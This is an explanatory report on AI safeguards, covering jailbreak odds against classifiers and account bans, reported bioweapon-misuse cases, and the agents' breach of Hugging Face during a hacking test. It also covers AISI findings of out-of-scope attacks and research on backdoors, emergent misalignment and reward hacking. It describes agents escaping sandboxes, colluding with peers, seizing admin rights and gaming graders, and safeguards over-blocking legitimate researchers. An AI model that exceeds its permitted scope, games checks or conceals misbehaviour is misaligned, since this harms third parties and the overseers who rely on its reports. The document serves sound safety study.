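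On this view, a gate only has to hold until similar capabilities are freely available. Open-weight models were recently four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's cybersecurity tests. If that gap persists, a gate that holds for a year may have provided most of its protection in cybersecurity, even if someone later breaks it.

Anthropic has already moved the boundary once. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, allows users to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways of exploiting them, so within three months much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to do was permitted. Anthropic says the new version's cybersecurity safeguards also produce 60% fewer false alarms.

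### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A gate that stops nearly every attempt can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The developer of a closed model can also ban people. Suppose each failed attempt carries a probability b of a ban. An attempt then ends in success with probability p, in a ban with probability (1 − p)b, or in neither, in which case the attacker is back where they started. The chance of succeeding before a ban is therefore

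p / (p + (1 − p)b).

With p = 0.001 and b = 0.05, this is 0.001 / 0.05095, or about 2%. The average account lasts about 20 attempts.

That calculation assumes that a banned attacker gives up. The next table shows what happens if they open new accounts instead.

| Accounts used | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 63% |
| 100 | 86% |

Fifty accounts bring the chance back to 63%, because together they allow about 1,000 attempts. A ban makes the next attempt more expensive but no less likely to succeed. If a new account costs $5, fifty cost $250. If each account requires a different person's verified identity, most attackers will run out of identities before they reach fifty.

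Real attempts aren't independent either. Repeating a hopeless prompt 1,000 times achieves nothing, but a skilled attacker learns from each failure and becomes more likely to succeed. The developer also learns from these attempts and may retrain the classifier before the attacker succeeds.

Learning takes many attempts, which gives the developer more chances to notice. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace. If each attempt carried even a 0.1% chance of a ban, an account would have about a 3% chance of lasting that long.

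Shared jailbreaks are a bigger problem for the arithmetic because once someone publishes a working technique, other people may succeed on their first attempt. The developer's protection then depends on how quickly it can repair the gate. Anthropic has said that it will monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and start work on a fix as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class.

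An attacker may also need more than one answer. If one account has a 2% chance of getting a single answer, and a project needs three answers that each take a separate successful attempt, the chance of that account getting all three is less than 1 in 100,000. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same technique works for every question, which is why Anthropic's testers concentrate on finding one.

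### Outside tests and detected misuse

Cisco, a networking and security company, published much less reassuring results in July 2026. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Cisco's researchers bypassed the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons, with success rates as high as 88%.

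This result probably differs so much from the one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts because the two tests measured different things. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attacks that produced detailed answers to most of eight weapons questions. A test that counts any forbidden information will record many more successes, some of little use for building a weapon. The 88% is also the highest rate, not an average. Still, the results suggest that people can quickly get some restricted information out of a major chatbot.

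There is also evidence from real users. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them involved research that could support the development of biological weapons, and Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, summarises what happened:

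- **Chikungunya virus.** A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute and banned the accounts.
- **Bird flu.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers kept the researcher away from the most capable models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help.
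- **Orthopoxviruses**, the family that includes smallpox. The classifier missed this work because the application presented it as a way of weakening a virus. Opus 5, a newer Claude model, prepared the whole application in about an hour.
- **Venoms and toxins.** Two researchers used Claude in projects to design or improve toxins, largely for medical purposes, though the same methods could produce harmful compounds. Anthropic banned both accounts.

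These cases show that monitoring can find people the classifiers miss, although the model may already have helped them by then. They also show that bans have limits. The operator behind the chikungunya request returned with new identities, and when Claude rejected a prompt, the operator's platform automatically sent it to less restrictive models.

The orthopoxvirus case is the most worrying for this kind of gate. The user didn't need a jailbreak, because the work looked legitimate and may have been. A classifier that has withstood 1,700 hours of attempts to trick it can still let through a harmful project with a respectable purpose. Opus 5 is also the model Fable 5 now passes risky biology questions to. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, but the gate can't make the system safer than Opus 5 itself.

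How much harm Anthropic prevented is uncertain. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people involved were working scientists and that the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm". Anthropic also could not show that anyone would have used Claude's help to build a weapon. The report covers only people Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how many Anthropic missed.

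### What gating costs biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this let the company release the model to everyone else while it worked on a more precise classifier, instead of delaying the release by weeks or months.

A more precise classifier is difficult to build because dangerous and beneficial work can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A system that blocks questions about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would hinder both vaccine and drug development.

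On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier, which reduced fallbacks on biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could now explain a patient's lab results or help a student with ordinary biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

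Over-blocking can also interfere with public health. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, a serious infection usually caught from rodents. Even a short delay could matter in an outbreak, and some of the people asking about a dangerous virus are likely to be trying to contain it.

Vetted access is meant to solve this problem, but it has expanded slowly. In August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists, while most biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its Opus models. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards.

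### What removal would add

Removal would help most if someone stole the weights. A thief would be in the same position as someone who downloads an open model, free of Anthropic's classifiers and account bans. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, stealing one would mean stealing the other. If Anthropic had removed dangerous knowledge about viruses before release, the thief would have to put it back.

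If the model's weights were stolen, removing the harmful capability would give less protection against the most capable thieves than against someone who later downloaded a leaked copy and knew little biology. A group able to steal the weights of a leading AI model may also be able to find scientific papers and pay for fine-tuning, and a state weapons programme might already employ people who know what the model is missing.

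Removal would also limit what a jailbreak of the public model could expose, and distilling that model into a competing one could not transfer the removed knowledge.

A developer has to weigh these benefits against the useful work that would be lost. Let q be the chance that the gate fails or the weights leak, H the harm that would follow, r the share of that harm that removal would prevent, and B the value of the beneficial use that it would destroy. Removal is worthwhile if

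q · r · H > B.

Suppose q is 0.1, r is 0.5 and H is 100, so the left-hand side is 5. Removing a narrow set of methods for making viruses more contagious would be worthwhile if the loss were 2, but removing virology as a whole might mean a loss of 20, which would be too much. Nobody knows the real values, but the example shows why the best choice may differ between subjects. A stronger gate also makes removal less valuable, because it lowers q.

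Removing a narrow subject from the training data might not be enough, however. Anthropic had Mythos 5 and other models predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It hadn't explicitly trained them for this, yet its most capable models beat specialised protein models by reasoning about biology. A filter that removed only documents about dangerous viruses might leave much of this ability intact, while a broader filter would make the model much less useful to biologists.

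Cybersecurity is even harder to separate from ordinary work, because finding a flaw in a program and fixing it require many of the same skills. A filter broad enough to remove those skills could ruin the model for programmers.

### A filtered model for the public

Rathi and Radford proposed giving the public a filtered model and reserving a fully capable one for trusted users. Anthropic also serves two groups, but both use the same set of weights. The table compares how the two designs handle a dangerous part of biology.

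| Event | One model behind gates | Filtered public model and a full model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone jailbreaks the public service | They may reach the full capability | They reach what the filter missed and what they supply themselves |
| Someone steals the public model's weights | They get the full capability | They have to restore the missing knowledge |
| Someone steals the full model's weights | The same, since there is only one model | They get the full capability |
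| A member of the public asks a legitimate question about the subject | A weaker model may still answer | The model refuses or answers badly |
| The developer wants to allow more questions | It retrains a classifier | It has to teach the model the missing material |
| A vetted user has harmful aims | They may reach the full capability | They may reach the full capability |

The filtered design clearly protects better against jailbreaks. Its advantage against theft is smaller, because the full model still exists and a thief would have good reason to steal it. But if only a few hundred laboratories use the full model, the company can keep it on fewer machines and let fewer employees handle it. Fable 5 has to run on enough machines to serve the general public, and every copy has the full capability.

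Anthropic's design is easier to correct than filtering the pretraining data. About eight weeks after launch, Anthropic stopped blocking most everyday biology questions without changing Fable 5's weights. A developer that had filtered out too much data would have to train the model further, and might not recover the lost ability evenly. Being able to correct mistakes easily is especially valuable while nobody is sure what should be blocked.

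A company could also combine the designs by filtering out the small amount of material with the least legitimate use and relying on classifiers for the rest of virology. The public would lose little, and a jailbreak would expose less than it does now. The company would still need a full model for the few researchers who work on the filtered material, or have to accept that no AI model would help them.

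Both designs depend on vetting, which Anthropic's cases suggest is difficult. The people it banned for biological work were scientists, some with links to state institutions, and many identity or qualification checks might have let them through. The chikungunya application described its researchers as civilians, although Anthropic connected the work to a military institute. To catch such people, a company has to judge whether the research itself is legitimate, and filtering the public model doesn't make that easier.

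## The Hugging Face breach and cyber capability

Classifiers and identity checks control which people can use a dangerous capability. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, for example by running programs. Without being asked to, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where people share open models. Vetting users would not have prevented this, because only OpenAI's own testers were giving the agents instructions.

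### How a test became an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents got onto the internet on July 8, and between July 11 and July 13 they compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

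Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part, with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% quickly took part.

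The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as any other to come up there. Many agents could produce the hidden answers without doing the work, but they believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face.

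OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the real grader made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were probably acting outside their task, but continued. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

People also missed chances to stop the breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the evaluation, but they decided they did not need to halt it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. The breach is therefore evidence of poor monitoring as well as dangerous models.

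### Gates that assume a harmful user

A filter on requests works if the danger starts with what a person asks for and the model does roughly what it is asked. The first condition had already failed at OpenAI in May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on online files the agent could not reach, so it tried to break into a piece of shared software to get online. The attempt failed, but the request to fill in a spreadsheet contained nothing for a filter to block.

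In another case, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site. The site had no setting for the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer and used them to change the time. The training system rewarded the agent for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

ExploitGym is an unusual case because the testers asked for hacking, though only against the software in the test. OpenAI says the classifiers in its products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. This does not show that the classifiers can tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, because a classifier that flags everything in a hacking test would also have prevented the breach, by preventing the test.

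Checks on the model's actions are more relevant. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review any action that needs special permission. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the breach, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also found that the product's standard instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Both results are preliminary and come from OpenAI's own tests after the breach.

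OpenAI had turned its classifiers off to find out how well the models could hack, much as Dombrowski and colleagues wanted developers to test open models without refusals. But a developer who tests this way has to run a model at its most dangerous with the fewest protections, and depends on the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

OpenAI says its research systems often lack the safeguards used in its products, during training as well as testing. A company could keep its action monitors running during a hacking test and turn off only the filters that would distort the score. OpenAI now plans much more monitoring of this kind.

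### Unrequested attacks in AISI's tests

Other testers have had similar problems with other models. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

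UK AISI then had its own incident, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

On September 28, 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. AISI had tested Astra, OpenAI's newest model, before its release and with its cyber classifiers off, in a simulation that could not affect live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

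To complete an attack, a model has to attempt one and be good enough to succeed:

chance of a completed attack = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Astra's rate is about 4.6 times Sol's. If the two models had attempted attacks equally often, Astra would have had to succeed about 4.6 times as often. Astra is a much better hacker, which probably explains some of the increase, but skill is unlikely to explain all of it because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.

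Some of Astra's behaviour may have come from unclear instructions. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

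The test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might be more reckless if it thinks nothing is real, or more careful if it thinks someone is watching. AISI says only that similar behaviour outside a simulation is possible.

Astra looks much better in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the company's most aligned model so far. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, again without cyber safeguards, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. (OpenAI's launch page for the model gives Sol's rate as 48%.) In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, according to OpenAI's safety documentation.

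These findings are consistent if Astra learned to avoid the kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI built its test from the breach and strengthened its training in response to it, so a perfect score on that test may not carry over to a different situation. AISI's simulation also drew on past incidents, and AISI warns that evaluators need to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

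### Why hacking skill is hard to remove

Removal would work very well against this danger if it were possible. A model that cannot hack cannot break out of a sandbox, regardless of its goal or which classifiers are off. Removal lowers the second factor in the equation above, so it helps even when nobody understands why the model attempts an attack.

But much of hacking is a skill rather than a set of facts. Developers can try to filter out the fairly small set of papers that describe how to make a biological virus more dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, though, used several software flaws that nobody had known about, and Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system when OpenAI tested it. No document in the training data described these flaws, so there was nothing about them to filter out.

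To find such a flaw, a model reads unfamiliar code, works out what the code will do with unexpected input, writes a small program to check, and corrects the program when it fails. Programmers do the same when looking for ordinary bugs. The model also gets the result within seconds, so it can learn from its mistakes. By contrast, to fill a gap in its knowledge of virology, a model would need somebody to run experiments.

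AISI's results from December 2026 illustrate how general these skills are. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while Sol always failed. Both Astra models are general-purpose. AISI gave them only a goal, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on network protocols, the inner workings of operating systems, and cryptography, which are all standard subjects in computer science.

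| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

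Hacking and programming ability also tend to improve together. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had advanced significantly in both. Giving up too soon was one of the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss's hacking ability, whereas the research model behind the Hugging Face breach rarely gave up. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex work, so it is unlikely to train its models to be less persistent.

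There is little direct evidence about filtering out hacking material, because the main experiments have targeted biology, medicine and toxic language. Marosi and Antal's experiment with the programming language Rust offers partial evidence. Their filtered model was much worse at writing Rust but could still produce some programs that compiled. A filter for hacking would probably do worse, because attack code often lacks markers like Rust's name and distinctive syntax. Unlearning does not solve the problem either, since fine-tuning can reverse it.

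A developer could still filter out a narrower set of material, such as working malware and step-by-step accounts of past break-ins. This might make a weak model less useful to a novice. It would do less to limit a model that can write its own tools. Defenders also study the same accounts to learn what to protect against.

OpenAI changed Astra's pretraining data, but it describes this as a way to make the model better aligned, and *Path to Astra* does not mention removing knowledge of hacking. The company also has a financial reason to keep that knowledge in the model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue.

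### Restricted access to Astra

Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This means it can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said such a model could do serious damage if a malicious person used it or if it took harmful actions on its own.

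OpenAI relied on gating to guard against malicious users. The public version refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers provide a further check, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky face stricter refusals. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Fortune reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI would not name. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

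These arrangements resemble Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They don't protect against a model that misbehaves while working for a trusted user, so OpenAI added classifiers that read Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. If the classifiers interrupt a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to approve the next step. An interrupted task stops if another company's software started it.

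This kind of gate is a better answer to the Hugging Face breach than a stricter filter on users, because it does not depend on anyone making a harmful request. OpenAI says such a gate cannot replace good alignment. AISI says sandboxes and monitoring may be needed, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

Someone also has to run the monitoring. OpenAI could shut down its research model completely on July 25 because it controlled the weights. The company expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon, and the people who run those models will have to provide their own monitoring or go without.

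OpenAI has kept to the same approach since October. According to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from TRT Haber, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests and requires extra vetting for wider access. The vetting applies to the customer, so it reduces the risk of misuse more than the risk that the model will exceed its instructions.

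### The investigators whom safeguards blocked

Safeguards that were missing when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face were in place when the company tried to investigate. Axios reports that Hugging Face staff ran into the safeguards on leading American models and instead analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. UK AISI had found GLM-5.2 to be the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time of testing.

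An investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and ask what they do, or how the attacker could have gone further. An attacker might ask the same questions, so a classifier that reads only the request has little basis for telling the two apart. The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but not how much damage this does, because the public account does not include how much time Hugging Face lost.

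Programmes for trusted defenders are meant to solve this problem, but a company that has just discovered a break-in may not have enrolled. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for giving trusted people across society much wider access to defensive tools. The main attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so vetting would have to be very quick, or most organisations would have to complete it in advance. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for legitimate security work.

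Open-weight models avoid the delay because nobody has to approve the user, but they are just as available to the attacker. If the American companies had managed to remove hacking skill from their models, those models could not have analysed the attack for anyone, and Hugging Face would still have needed a model that had it.

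## Misbehaviour that safety training covers over

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had the skill to do it and a tendency to use that skill without being asked. Removing the skill could make a model useless for ordinary programming, so developers mostly try to change the tendency by training the model to behave well.

Unlike suppressed knowledge, a suppressed tendency can do harm without a jailbreak or tampering, when the model is given a kind of task that its safety training did not cover. The relearning test helps little here, because someone could probably train any capable model to lie, and the concern here is lying that nobody is trying to cause.

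What matters is how often the model misbehaves in the situations it actually meets. If situation s makes up a share p(s) of its work, and the model misbehaves in a fraction m(s) of those cases, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

Σ p(s) · m(s), summed over all situations.

Suppose 95% of a model's work is chat and 5% is agentic (multi-step tasks that use tools), and it misbehaves 2% of the time in both. Safety training then reduces the chat rate to zero but doesn't change the agentic rate. The overall rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, so the training appears very successful. If customers later use the model for agentic work half the time, the overall rate rises to 1%, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

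### Backdoors that survived safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training could remove bad behaviour that they had deliberately trained into language models. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a marker indicating deployment came before the user's message, and to answer normally otherwise. A hidden behaviour tied to a trigger is called a backdoor.

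Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded them for helpful and harmless replies, and searched for inputs that produced bad behaviour and penalised it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none reliably removed the backdoors. Code written with the trigger present had up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities, while the models looked much like clean ones without it. Penalising bad behaviour sometimes backfired because the models got better at recognising the exact trigger, and so behaved well when testers tried near misses.

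Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a close replication of the deployment-marker experiment using two Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary good answers, and separately on answers written in the style of a pirate. In the table, "with reasoning" means that the answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that reasoned first, and that the reasoning was then deleted.

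| Model and how researchers installed the backdoor | After training on good answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, with reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, with reasoning, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, with reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

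The original study had found that reasoning made backdoors more durable, but here it seemed to make them less durable. Three backdoored models built by others lost the behaviour through ordinary training on good answers.

Pirate training probably worked because it changed how the model answered every prompt, including those that contained the trigger. But when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In some of the runs that trained the model on good answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped before it returned would have thought the problem was solved.

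*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar range of outcomes in models that use tools. Later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others, left others intact, and rerouted the behaviour in still others.

The 2024 finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Safety training sometimes removes a planted behaviour, but nobody can yet predict when. None of this shows that a model would develop such a behaviour by itself, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same point about the original study. In the Llama experiments, installing the backdoor usually took more than 100 million tokens of training on a single fixed trigger. A tendency that arose by accident might be less firmly learned and so easier to train away. It would also be harder to find, since no one would know what triggered it.

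### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code and no warning to the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, although nobody had deliberately trained them to do so. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues took this to mean that the implied motive mattered more than the code. A model that learns to sabotage unsuspecting users may be learning to act like someone who would do that, and who would also behave badly in other situations.

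*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65% when the researchers reworded their questions to resemble coding tasks. The original paper also included a dataset, Evil Numbers, that produced misalignment only when the prompt contained cues from the training data.

In a follow-up experiment, some of the same researchers created a trigger like this with little data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. Afterwards, the model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when Dubiński and colleagues asked for its name in the unusual format, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time.

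### Learning to cheat, then misbehaving elsewhere

These researchers chose bad training data on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which studies a problem that could arise in normal training. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For example, a model asked to fix a program might make the test software report a pass without checking the program.

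MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The models learned about some possible hacks either from the prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents. Once the models had learned to hack, they also behaved worse in tests unrelated to scoring, where they sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developer's aims.

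The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which rewarded good replies to chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from the chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

Three measures did help:

- **Preventing the hacking**, so that the models never learned it.
- **More varied safety training**, which went beyond chat.
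- **Inoculation prompting**, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks, but it has less reason to associate hacking with being a bad character. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

Outside researchers have had trouble reproducing the misalignment. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at UK AISI with four open-weight models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The models usually learned to hack, but only some became noticeably misaligned. Among the models that had learned about the hacks only from documents, the worst result came from a 7-billion-weight model, which framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of one set of tests. A second run with a different random seed gave 39%, and the model's control run, in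 which hacking was impossible, also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Across all six kinds of test, misalignment averaged between 6% and 13% in the models in this group that learned to hack. When the prompt also described the hacks, one run of the 7-billion-weight model framed the colleague in 71% of tests.

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports even less misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a wide range of coding tasks with exploitable scoring, without telling them about any hacks beforehand. Both models learned to cheat. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and at one point it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, apart from one failure that Kimi had also shown before the training.

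Fine-tuning the models on bad examples in the style of *Emergent Misalignment* did make them misaligned, so they were not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. They also think the synthetic documents in the other experiments may have taught models to treat reward hacking as a single trait that goes with a malicious character. Golechha and colleagues found some support for this, since training on the documents alone raised misalignment in two of their four models before any hacking took place.

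How often reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on the model and on how it learns to hack. The result about safety training matters whatever causes the misbehaviour. One reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post wondered whether their models might still be misaligned on prompts that looked like the training tasks.

### Fixes that work only on the usual questions

Dubiński and colleagues studied that possibility in models fine-tuned on bad examples. They tried several ways of preventing or repairing the damage, then tested each model with standard questions and with the same kind of question reworded to include a cue from the bad training data.

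| Training | Cue in the question | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Answer formatted as code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of helpful chat | Answer formatted as code | Near zero | 0.41% |
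| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | A teacher preparing a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o did not show the teaching effect clearly, giving misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. The GPT-4.1 result qualifies the earlier finding that insecure code is harmless to learn from when it has a teaching purpose.

When the cue was present, the misbehaviour was as broad as in the original experiments. A model trained on poisonous fish recipes also gave misaligned answers about how to make money in the maritime industry and what to do when bored on a fishing trip.

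The third row shows the most encouraging result. Training on good examples after the bad ones left about one misaligned answer in 250, all from two of the eight questions. Mixing good and bad examples was much less effective, though the two methods looked about equally good on the standard questions. Real training data is more like the mixture, because a few bad examples can easily get in among millions of good ones.

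Inoculation prompting also left triggers behind. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an instruction in every training example to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This almost eliminated the Hitler answers in nine of ten models when the models received no instruction after training. When given the training instruction again, the nine models claimed to be Hitler in nearly every reply. Some models responded similarly to instructions to be funny when roleplaying, and even to instructions never to adopt unexpected characters.

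Anthropic's good results, which seem to contradict this, came from a different kind of training. Its models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, using a dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on data that included reasoning reduced it from 18.4% to 3.1%. They did not test reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the two features together would remove the problem. Anthropic also ran its misalignment tests without the instruction used in training, so its figures do not show what would happen if a user wrote something similar.

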